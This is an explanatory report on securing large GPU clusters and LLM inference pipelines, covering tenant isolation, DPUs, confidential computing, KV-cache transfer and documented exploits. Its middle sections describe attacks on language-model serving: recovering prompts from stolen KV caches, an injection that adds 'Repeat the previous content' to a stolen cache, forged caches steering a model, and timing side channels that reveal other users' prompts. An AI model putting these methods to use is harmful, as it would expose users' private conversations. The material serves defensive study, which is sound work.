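# Security of AI Infrastructure at Scale: Machine-to-Machine Trust, DPU Isolation and Inference Pipelines in GPU Clusters

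## What is in a large GPU cluster, and who must trust whom?

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that hold graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Fast networks join the servers so that thousands of GPUs can work on one job. The industry calls a data centre built for this purpose an AI factory. The operator is the organisation that runs the hardware and its management software. A tenant is a customer or team whose workloads run on a cluster that others also use. An AI factory has to keep intruders out, like any data centre, but it also has to keep tenants apart, because many of them use the same hardware at once and a single answer from a language model may now pass through the memories of several machines.

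Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws roughly 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and reports that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. NVIDIA fits about 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, the 2026 generation, into a 100-megawatt AI factory. Colossus 2 runs on the previous generation, Blackwell, and the figures in the company filing used in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) add up to roughly 440,000 GPUs.

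### From one server to a whole data centre

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts NVIDIA's share of the AI accelerator market at about 92%, so NVIDIA's designs are a fair guide to what most clusters contain. NVIDIA describes a server in its Vera Rubin design as a flat tray with two general-purpose processors and four GPUs. The processors and their operating system are the host, which prepares work and sends it to the GPUs. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of its own very fast memory. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay in that memory for as long as the model is in service.

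The tray has two kinds of network card. ConnectX-9 cards link the GPUs to GPUs in other racks. The other kind is a data processing unit (DPU), in this design a BlueField-4. The DPU is a second computer inside the tray, with its own 64-core processor, memory and operating system. The operator can keep control of it even when a tenant controls everything on the host. The tray also contains a management controller, a small chip that lets the operator switch the machine on and off and service its firmware (the built-in software that runs before any operating system).

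NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for companies that build AI clouds, describes a Blackwell-generation rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays and 9 trays of switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs. NVLink lets any GPU in the rack exchange data with any other, and software can treat all 72 as one large accelerator. This improves speed but complicates security, because a GPU can reach beyond its own server. Sixteen racks make up a block of 1,152 GPUs, and the design allows up to 64 blocks, or 73,728 GPUs.

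Four networks run through all this.

| Network | What it connects | Speed in the Vera Rubin design |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | GPUs within one rack | 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, both directions together |
| East-west | GPU servers across racks | 1.6 terabits per second per GPU |
| North-south | Servers to users, storage and services | 800 gigabits per second per tray |
| Management | Management controllers, switches, power equipment | 1 gigabit per second per tray (Blackwell figure) |

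The first row is in bytes and the others are in bits. NVLink gives each GPU about 14.4 terabits per second in each direction, nine times the GPU's share of east-west network bandwidth.

The slowest network, which an attacker would most like to reach, belongs to the control plane, the software and channels that configure a system rather than carry its data. In a Rubin cluster, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, this network connects the management controllers of both the host and the DPU, the switches, the storage and the power shelves. The same document says that ordinary users never need direct access to those ports and that the operator should isolate them.

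### Ways of sharing a cluster

Operators rent out this hardware whole or in parts. With bare metal, a tenant rents an entire server, and the operator runs no hypervisor (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) on it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* rates this as the best isolation a tenant can get on a single server, since the machine has no other tenants and the operator has far less access to it. It also costs the most, partly because the operator must wipe the memory, erase the local drives and return every device's firmware to a known good state when the tenant leaves.

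Cloud companies usually enforce their rules in the hypervisor, but a bare-metal server doesn't have one. A tenant with full control of the host can change any network setting stored on it. The operator can instead put the rules on the DPU, which sits between the host and the network.

Virtual machines cost less, and NVIDIA expects them to suit most needs. Each tenant gets a separate operating system, and the hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. Two tenants may then share a physical server, which NVIDIA calls "inherently less secure" than one tenant per server and advises against where there is a choice. Containers are packaged programs that share the core of one operating system, and software called Kubernetes usually assigns them to machines. Containers separate workloads less strongly than virtual machines do, because a flaw in the shared core can expose every container on the machine.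 NVIDIA therefore recommends giving each virtual machine to exactly one tenant and using containers inside it for that tenant's own jobs.

A cloud provider can also rent out part of a GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) names two mechanisms for this. Multi-Instance GPU partitions the chip, and Multi-Process Service lets several programs use one GPU together. NVIDIA already supported a separate virtual machine on each partition with the A100, which is several generations old.

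People who use the same chatbot share hardware more closely than customers who rent it. When thousands of them send prompts, their data sits in the memory of the same GPUs, under the same serving program, and only the correctness of that program keeps one person's text out of another person's answer. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a system for tracking whose data a GPU is working on. Its threat model includes an attacker who can take over the serving program and point one user's computation at another user's data.

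### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it.

For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. These numbers don't change once the model has computed them, so the server stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. That store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

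$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel copies of the mechanism), $d$ the count of numbers per head, $b$ the bytes per number and $n$ the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs about 0.33 megabytes, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes. This fits with Noor and colleagues' remark that long conversations and documents take up tens of gigabytes per session.

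The model computes the KV cache from the prompt, so anyone who can read the cache has a transformed copy of what the user wrote. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) therefore lists KV cache entries among the assets its security design has to protect, along with prompts and model weights.

Prefill processes many tokens in parallel and is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate. Decode does little arithmetic per token but has to read the model's weights and the cache from memory each time, so it is limited by memory speed. *Callo* (2026) notes that if prefill and decode share a GPU, one user's long prompt delays other users' answers. Many operators therefore run the two phases on separate machines. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, describes how a prefill machine processes the prompt and builds the cache. The cache then moves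 directly from that machine's GPU memory to the GPU memory of a decode machine, which writes the answer.

The gain from this separation depends on the set-up. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) cites one early system that reported 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, and another that served up to 7.4 times as many requests within its delay limits. The direct benefit is that operators can control the wait for the first token separately from the pace of the rest, but the same paper cautions that separation does not in itself raise throughput. *HAWK* (2026) describes the split as widely adopted in real serving platforms.

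The transfer in the middle uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the other's operating system. The operating system only helps set up the buffers beforehand. To write into a remote machine's memory, the sender needs a memory address and the key that goes with it (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *fabric-lib*). On the 400-gigabit cards used in that paper, the 33-gigabyte cache from the example above would take about two-thirds of a second to move. At Vera Rubin's 1.6 terabits per second, it would take a quarter of that time.

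### Why a firewall at the edge is not enough

Data centres traditionally put their firewalls where the internal network meets the outside world. NVIDIA's reference layout still has them there, in a dedicated edge cluster, and they remain useful against outsiders. But most of a GPU cluster's network capacity does not lead to that edge. NVIDIA counts 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth on each Vera Rubin tray, of which 6.4 go east-west (to other GPU servers) and 0.8 go north-south (to everything else). For a full rack, that is about 115 terabits per second east-west and 14 north-south, excluding NVLink. No operator could send all of that through a central firewall without slowing the network. Even the DPU in each tray has too little bandwidth for the east-west traffic, so NVIDIA has the DPU install the firewall rules and the faster ConnectX cards apply them.

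When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the KV cache has to move between them instead of staying within one machine. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) cites test runs on coding agents in which about half of the cache on the decode side had arrived over the network from prefill machines. An edge firewall may inspect the incoming request, but these transfers don't pass through it. A firewall in the host's operating system can't inspect them either, because RDMA bypasses the operating system.

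There is a simpler objection as well. A hostile tenant is already behind the firewall, having paid to be there.

### Three parties with reasons for distrust

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes mutual distrust among the owner of a model, the owner of the data it processes and the operator of the hardware it runs on.

The model owner fears that someone will copy the weights. Jain and colleagues point out that the weights are an unusually good target because they stay in GPU memory through millions of requests, and a competitor who obtained them could run the model at almost no extra cost. The model owner is also a threat to the other parties. Its software may contain malicious code or try to break out onto the host, and it could keep or leak users' prompts.

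The data owner might be a hospital with patient records or a law firm with case files. It has to worry that the operator could read its data in memory and that the model owner could misuse it. The data owner has the least power over the machines, but it can still query a model repeatedly to train an imitation of it. Asad and colleagues state that hardware protection does nothing to prevent this.

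The operator must guard against its own tenants because NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes it "ultimately responsible" for keeping them apart. If one tenant breaks into another's data, the operator has failed. The operator also has the most power to do harm. Someone with sufficient access on its side can read memory through the hypervisor, intercept traffic, copy disks or switch off a workload.

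Real arrangements often don't divide neatly into three separate companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at Colossus 2 and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as the users. Anthropic is therefore a tenant of a company that develops competing models. A middleman may also rent machines from a cloud company and resell the computing, and it then wants to hide its customers' work from that cloud company. According to Asad and colleagues, the main safeguard in all these relationships today is a contract. A contract gives the injured party someone to sue, but it doesn't stop an engineer with access to the hypervisor from reading the memory.

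### Which attacker does each protection stop?

A malicious tenant starts with legitimate access to some machines and tries to reach others. An outsider who takes over an honest tenant's software is just as dangerous, because the intruder gains everything the tenant had. This attacker does not control the hypervisor, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) considers it able to use side channels, which are ways to infer secrets from timing, contention or other effects of a computation without reading the data. Jain and colleagues also consider a tenant whose GPU is on the same NVLink network as the victim's, a position specific to GPU clusters.

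A malicious operator already controls the hypervisor, the management software and the hardware configuration. The operator can be the whole company, a single dishonest administrator, or someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

A person with physical access works below all the software and might attach a recording device to the connection between host and GPU. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, earlier work that rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded traffic on that connection alone.

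The two main protections guard against different parties. A DPU mainly protects the operator and the other tenants from a tenant. It works because the operator writes the rules and the tenant's software cannot change them. It does very little for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the operator can rewrite the rules at any time. If the operator is honest and competent, DPUs should make it harder for a tenant's neighbours to break in.

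Confidential computing protects a tenant from the operator. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, which makes it a confidential VM, and a matching mode on the GPU extends the protection to the data and code there. The tenant can check which device, firmware and software are running without relying on the operator, because the hardware can produce a signed statement of them, called an attestation. The tenant still has to trust the chip makers and the rest of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

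A confidential VM and a DPU cannot replace each other. A confidential VM can run a hostile program as easily as an honest one, and the operator then sees less of what the program is doing, which if anything makes outside controls such as the DPU more important. For the tenant using the confidential VM, the DPU is part of the operator's equipment, and Asad and colleagues' rule is to give such equipment only encrypted data. This separation settles most questions about who benefits from which device, though encrypted memory also helps protect a tenant from a neighbour who has broken into the hypervisor.

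*Here is a GIFT* presents two versions of one system with different trust assumptions. The basic version trusts the operating system and the hypervisor, and protects users against a compromised serving program. The second version, GIFT-CC, does the same job but does not trust the hypervisor. Its threat model includes an administrator at a cloud company who collects users' data for training. To protect against this, the designers had to add confidential computing underneath the system.

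These guarantees are weakest against physical access, and a DPU offers no defence against somebody who can open the server. Asad and colleagues do not trust the cloud company's hypervisor, but they do trust whoever houses the machines not to probe the memory or swap its modules, and they acknowledge that this is usually the same company. There is a practical case for this distinction, because an administrator can read memory through a hypervisor remotely and on thousands of machines, while tampering with a memory module means sending a person with special equipment to one particular tray. The design needs the assumption because such physical attacks work against current processors. Asad and colleagues cite three demonstrations, BadRAM in 2024 and Battering RAM and TEE.Fail in 2025. GIFT-CC does include one physical attack in its threat model, the cold boot, in which the attacker reads what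 remains in memory chips after cutting the power. Encrypting the memory leaves that attacker with only ciphertext, but it is a much weaker defence against one who can manipulate the memory while the machine is running.

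## Where can an inference pipeline be attacked?

Few attackers will ever have physical access to a server. It is much easier to find a program that handles requests and acts on messages without checking where they came from, and then send it a message. Running prefill and decode on separate machines adds several messages between such programs. Licker and colleagues describe these messages in detail for the system they built at Perplexity, an AI search company, so this section uses that system as its example. They did not test forged messages, so what one could do there is an inference from the design.

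### One request, step by step

The user's request first reaches a gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, developers and companies use LiteLLM to manage API keys and costs in one place and to route traffic to many models. The gateway checks the user's key and forwards the prompt to a scheduler. The scheduler has to rely on that check because the prompt carries no proof of who wrote it. Anyone who could bypass the gateway and reach the scheduler might get answers for free or charge them to another customer. The user's identity also tends to be lost at this point. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that the serving engines vLLM and SGLang and the cache store LMCache look up stored caches by the tokens alone, with no record of whose tokens they were.

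The scheduler picks one prefill machine and one decode machine, then sends the request to the decode machine, which treats it as genuine. An attacker impersonating the scheduler could flood the decode machine with junk requests until legitimate users' requests time out. If the attacker could also impersonate the scheduler to the gateway, they would receive every prompt in readable form.

The decode machine then sets aside pages (fixed-size pieces of GPU memory) for the KV cache. It sends the prefill machine the prompt and the page numbers, and the prefill machine writes the cache to whatever pages the message lists. An attacker who forges or alters this message could direct the write to pages that hold another user's conversation, if the prefill machine already has the memory key for those pages. In Licker and colleagues' published interface, the function that sends the message takes an address,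 the message and a callback, but no credential, so an operator would need to authenticate the machines in another layer.

During the transfer, the prefill machine writes the cache into the decode machine's GPU memory one layer at a time, while it is still computing the later layers. The decode machine's processor takes no part in the writes. The writes carry a 32-bit number, and software on the decode machine counts the arrivals with that number and starts the answer when the count reaches the expected total. This works even when the network delivers data out of order, and the prefill machine sends no completion message. But the count does not show who sent a write or what was in it. A forged write could start the answer before the real cache is complete. It could also replace part of the conversation with text that the user never wrote.

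Even uncompromised machines can mix up users' data here too. If the decode machine cancels a request, it must not reuse the pages until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped writing, because a late write would overwrite their new contents. A false confirmation could let one user's cache be written into memory that now belongs to another user's request. The machines also exchange heartbeat messages. If the prefill machine's heartbeats stop, the decode machine cancels the request after a timeout, on the assumption that writes can no longer arrive either. An attacker who blocked the heartbeats but not the writes would break this assumption.

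The decode machine streams the answer back to the user, and anyone who could insert messages into that stream would control what the user reads. Many operators also keep the cache after the answer is finished, since the next request may begin with the same text. vLLM splits a prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and looks up the cache for each block by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. The hash covers the tokens, not the numbers in the cache, so a server could not detect wrong numbers by comparing hashes. If an attacker replaced the entry for a popular system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts in front of each user's text, every later request that reused the entry would start from the forged context.

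### Why the cache usually travels in the clear

In the earlier example of a model with 80 layers, each token produces about 0.33 megabytes of data, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 3.3 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit network card can move that in about 66 milliseconds. To keep up with the card, the sender would have to encrypt 50 gigabytes per second and the receiver would have to decrypt at the same rate.

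*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always process, move and store KV caches unencrypted for this reason. In the paper's test, encryption with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that rate, encrypting the 3.3-gigabyte cache would take almost ten seconds, while transferring it takes a fifteenth of a second. In the same test, computing a cache took only slightly longer than encrypting it, at 3,439 milliseconds per gigabyte.

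The AES figure is a worst case, though. Luo and colleagues measured a serial implementation in PyTorch, a Python library, without custom GPU code. It ran at about 2.6 gigabits per second, some 150 times slower than the network card, and is a poor guide to the speed of dedicated encryption circuits in a card. Measurements by Licker and colleagues also suggest that encryption needn't match the network's speed, because one layer is sent while the GPU computes the next. They served a model with 235 billion parameters. With a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, each layer took 2.3 milliseconds to compute and 0.7 to send. With 128,000 tokens, it took 35 milliseconds to compute and 1.6 to send. Encryption could therefore be about three times slower than the transfer on the short prompt, and about twenty times slower on the long one, before users would notice much. The software AES is too slow even for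 that, but the ten-second delay overstates the case for leaving caches in plaintext.

Stored caches have the same problem, and it lasts longer. Even services that run the model under confidential computing often move the cache out of protected memory to increase throughput, according to Luo and colleagues. The operator then has access to the users' caches without breaking into anything.

### What a stolen cache reveals

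Luo and colleagues assume the attacker is the company running the inference service, which has both the cache and the model's weights. They tried three attacks on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

The inversion attack recovers a layer's input from a token's key or value, which the model computes by multiplying that input by fixed matrices. If such a matrix is invertible, the attacker can multiply by its inverse to recover the input. In the first layer, that input is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, so the attacker only has to look up which token it belongs to. In deeper layers, the input already mixes information from the whole context, and the attack returns noise. Most recent models also use smaller, non-square matrices to save cache space, and these usually have no inverse.

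In the collision attack, the attacker runs their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far plus one candidate token, and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token's entry is much closer to the stolen one than the wrong tokens' entries are, so the attacker accepts a candidate whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the average of its batch, then moves on to the next position. Any single layer of the cache is enough. On a 1-billion-parameter model, trying only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds per layer and kept 96% of the accuracy. An attacker who can also submit prompts and see the resulting caches can measure how close right tokens usually come and set a better threshold.

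In the injection attack, the attacker loads the complete stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content" and reads the output.

Luo and colleagues scored the recovered text by how closely its meaning matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Each range covers the first, middle and last layers.

| Model under attack | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with better threshold | Injection |
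|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.67–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.65–0.87 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, attacker has only the base model | 0.08 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attacker has only LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.09 |

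For five of the seven models, an attacker with the right weights and a well-chosen threshold recovers practically the whole prompt. Fine-tuning a public model gives only partial protection, because the base model's weights are still close enough to use in the attack. The weights of a different model are useless, even if it has the same size and developer. Keeping weights secret should therefore help against an outsider who steals a cache, but not against an operator who also has the weights. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. The collision attack doesn't depend on the model being small, but each guess requires running the model, so the attack takes more compute on a larger one.

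With the right weights, the injection attack recovers less than a collision attack with a well-chosen threshold, but it also suggests a risk from forged caches. The model followed a new instruction added to a cache from elsewhere, so it would presumably continue just as readily from a cache that an attacker had made up.

As a defence, Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block of the cache before it leaves the GPU:

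$$K' = S\,P\,(K + A)\,M$$

Here $K$ holds the keys of one block, with one row per token. $S$ and $M$ are secret invertible matrices, and $P$ shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block. $A$ is a secret mask of large entries, which later let the server work out the shuffle without having stored it. The operator can build $M$ into the model's weights in advance to reduce the work done while a user waits. The scheme treats values the same way as keys.

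KV-Cloak's steps are all reversible, so the model's answers should stay the same. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not change for any of the six models that Luo and colleagues checked. The similarity scores of all three attacks fell below 0.1, about what a random string would get. Adding random noise to the cache instead lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.28, and noise of the same strength did not stop the collision attack on the models where they tried it. KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 50 milliseconds for the 3.3-gigabyte cache, which Luo and colleagues put at 0.45% of prefill time.

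KV-Cloak may be weak with small blocks. For blocks of $b$ tokens and $d$ numbers per head, Luo and colleagues estimate that recovering the secret matrices takes on the order of $(b^2d + bd^2) \times b!$ steps, which they call infeasible. But with $b = 16$, the block size in their accuracy tests, and $d = 128$, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{18}$. A single modern GPU can do more than $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second, so one server could finish in hours or days unless the formula omits a large constant. By comparison, trying every key of the AES cipher would take at least $10^{38}$ attempts. Blocks of 32 tokens raise the figure for KV-Cloak to about $10^{41}$, which does look infeasible. KV-Cloak also hides the cache without signing it, so a decode machine has no signature to check for forgery.

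### Reading prompts from response times

An attacker who can't access the cache may still learn what is in it from response times. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the cache for the shared part and start answering sooner. Addagada measured the difference on an A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model and a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without a stored cache and 32.8 milliseconds with one. A customer can guess how someone else's prompt begins, and a fast reply confirms the guess. They can then add more text to the guess and try again.

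Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks of this kind against SGLang. The table gives the share of targets that each attack recovered within 10,000 guesses.

| Attack | What it recovers | 14B model | 8B model | 1.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | Next token, from 467 candidates | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% |
| InputSnatch | A name and a condition, 500 candidates each | 59.4% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
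| OptiLeak | A sensitive token | 68.8% | 81.8% | 67.6% |

EarlyBird and InputSnatch rely on the length of the delay, which is greater on large models. OptiLeak submits many guesses together and uses the order of the replies, which would explain why it works about as well on the small model.

These rates would not hold everywhere. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap between cached and uncached requests grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, and shrinks on faster GPUs. Under heavy load the gap almost disappeared, because queueing delays were much larger than the time saved by caching. Attacks that measure delay are therefore harder to carry out against a busy service than a quiet one.

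The serving engine also affects how hard a timing attack is. SGLang matches prompts token by token, so an attacker can confirm one token at a time. vLLM matches whole blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess all 16 before seeing any effect. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $10^{83}$ possibilities. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that timing attacks are impractical on modern systems. Addagada agrees for free text but not for prompts that follow a template, which are common in business software. If an application always sends "Show transactions for account …", an attacker who knows the template only has to guess the account number, which has $10^8$ possibilities if it is eight digits long. Checking whether one particular account came up recently takes a single request, whatever the block size. Addagada's argument seems right, so large blocks protect free text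 much better than prompts that follow a template.

Sharing prompt caches between customers was common when researchers last surveyed it. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that response times revealed caching at 8 of the 17 commercial providers tested. At 7 of them, one customer's request could speed up any other customer's. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. Providers may have changed their settings since.

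The obvious remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM already supports this by adding a salt, a secret value for each customer, to the hash, so identical prompts from different customers no longer match. In the tests by Yan and Zhang, separate caches cut all three attacks to 1% or less. But the server then has to process the same system prompt again for every customer. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the median wait for the first token rose by 44 to 46%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the server reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache was still handling about 1.6 times as much. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of requests began with the same text as another user's, so how much separate caches slow the server will depend a good deal on what customers send.

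Several designs try to prevent these attacks without giving up all cache sharing. Pennas and colleagues watch for text that several users reuse, and isolate only the suspicious parts. This achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache, but delay the reply once somebody has tried several continuations of the same sensitive text. An ordinary user waits about 150 milliseconds, while a suspected attacker waits 418, as if the cache were empty. Each of the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. By default, however, the first guess is not delayed, and Addagada's account check needs only one. Addagada proposes applying the salt only from the point where private text begins. Based on the measured times, this would keep an estimated 93% of the benefit of sharing when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are common to everyone, and 63% when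 1,500 are. However, somebody has to decide where the private text begins, and Addagada tested the security of salting only in simulation.

Newer forms of cache reuse create other leaks. Many applications search a document collection and insert the relevant passages into the prompt, after instructions that differ from user to user. Ordinary caching can't reuse these passages because the prompts differ at the start. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such a mismatch shrank the attacker's timing signal from 17.7 milliseconds to 0.06. But LMCache can also reuse a passage in the middle of a prompt. It loads whole chunks and recomputes the tokens left over at the edge, which takes a time that depends on the length of the private text in front. Sun and colleagues used this timing to find the exact length and then recover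 the text token by token, with as few as 63 requests per token. Their success rate reached 100% in the best case, when the text came from a limited set of possibilities.

### One mistake in many serving engines

Attacks on caches take some skill. Flaws in the serving software can be much easier to exploit and can give an intruder control of the whole machine. One family of these flaws came from how a serving engine's processes communicate.

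Python programs often exchange data in a format called pickle. A pickled object can contain instructions that run when the receiver unpacks it, so anyone who can deliver a pickled message can run code on the receiving machine. In 2024, Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked pickled messages from a network socket without checking the sender. The socket used ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library whose Python version can receive and unpickle a message in one function call.

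Oligo then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to the next, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that November. The developers probably had no reason to look at the socket code, because it worked and would have been harmless on a private network with only trusted machines.

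The fixes differ in how much of the risk they remove. Meta switched to JSON in October 2024, and Modular switched to a format called msgpack in June 2025. Neither format runs code when a program unpacks it, so a forged message can at worst contain bad data. In May 2025, vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. Attackers without the key can't forge valid messages, but an intruder on a machine that holds it could presumably still send them. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none.

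Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any by criminals. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle, so an open socket doesn't prove the flaw is present, but nobody outside should be able to reach an engine's internal sockets.

The same mistake appeared in 2026 in code that exists only because prefill and decode now run on separate machines. LightLLM, another serving engine, has a master process that coordinates the two groups of workers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this process unpickled whatever arrived at certain network addresses, without authentication, in version 1.1.0 and earlier. In at least one real system, then, an attacker can take over the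 machine by sending a false message to the coordinator. LightLLM used WebSockets instead of ZeroMQ, so a developer who looked for the ShadowMQ pattern by searching the code for the library's name would have missed it.

### What attackers have exploited

Criminals have attacked AI clusters on a large scale, mostly through Ray, an open-source framework that distributes Python programs over many machines. Ray accepts jobs over the network without a password, and a job can be any program. Its maintainers do not consider this a flaw, because they intend Ray for strictly controlled networks and tell users to provide security outside it. Vulnerability databases still list the missing password check as CVE-2023-48022, and there is no patch.

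Attackers were already exploiting Ray in late 2023. Oligo made the campaign public in March 2024 and reported thousands of compromised servers, on which intruders had mined cryptocurrency and stolen secrets and data from running AI workloads. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign by a different group. The group used Ray's own scheduler to run its program on every machine in the cluster. It looked for NVIDIA GPUs, hid its use of them from Ray's monitoring, and limited itself to about 60% of the processors so that the owners wouldn't notice. It also searched for cloud passwords and opened remote control connections, one of which lasted 22 hours. GitLab removed the account that distributed the malware on 5 November, but the group was operating again from GitHub by 10 November.

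Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes all exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and some are honeypots that researchers set up to attract attackers. It still shows that the advice about controlled networks achieved little.

A second flaw in Ray exposes even people who follow that advice. Ray tried to reject requests from web browsers by checking whether a text field in the request began with "Mozilla", but a web page can change that field. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that a malicious page or advertisement could therefore reach Ray through the browser of a developer running Ray. The developer's computer is inside the trusted network, so a firewall at the edge offers little protection. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In November 2025 the official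 record listed only a proof of concept. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed real attacks and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

Attackers have also exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. CISA added it to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. LiteLLM had a function for testing a connection to an external tool before saving it. The function accepted a complete configuration, including a command for the gateway to run, from any user with a valid login (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone with an ordinary customer's key could therefore take control of a machine that handles everyone's prompts and API keys. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

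In all three confirmed cases, someone ran their own code through an interface that trusted its callers too much. None of these reports describes a criminal reconstructing prompts from a stolen KV cache or timing another customer's requests, and the evidence for those attacks comes from laboratories. The lack of reported timing attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because the attacker sends only ordinary requests and the victim has nothing to notice. Reconstruction from stolen caches may be absent because an intruder who can run code on a serving machine can often read the prompts directly.

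## How do services identify each other when workers come and go?

Ray and LightLLM accepted commands from any program that could reach them over the network. Accepting commands this way was tolerable when an administrator installed each server by hand and knew its address. In a GPU cluster, a scheduler such as Kubernetes starts workers when traffic rises and may remove them minutes later. A removed worker's address may then go to a program that does a different job. If a decode machine still has that address on its list of prefill machines, it will send a user's prompt to the new program.

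Being on the internal network proves even less, because an intruder who has taken over one worker is on that network too. Code that no employee wrote sometimes also has access to it. vLLM's operator guide, *Security*, describes an optional tool that lets a model run Python programs in a container. The container has no network isolation by default, so a malicious prompt could lead the model to write code that contacts internal services.

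Workload identity gives each running program a name that it can prove wherever it runs. The best-known specification is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is the open-source software that implements it. *AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies using SPIFFE in production. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example spiffe://factory.example/model-a/decode. The first part, factory.example, is the trust domain, which covers all workloads named by the same authority.

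### How SPIRE identifies a worker

A SPIRE server holds the signing keys and a list of registration entries. Each entry contains a name, the machines where a workload with that name may run, and the properties the workload must have, such as a particular container image. Every machine also runs a SPIRE agent, a small program unrelated to AI agents.

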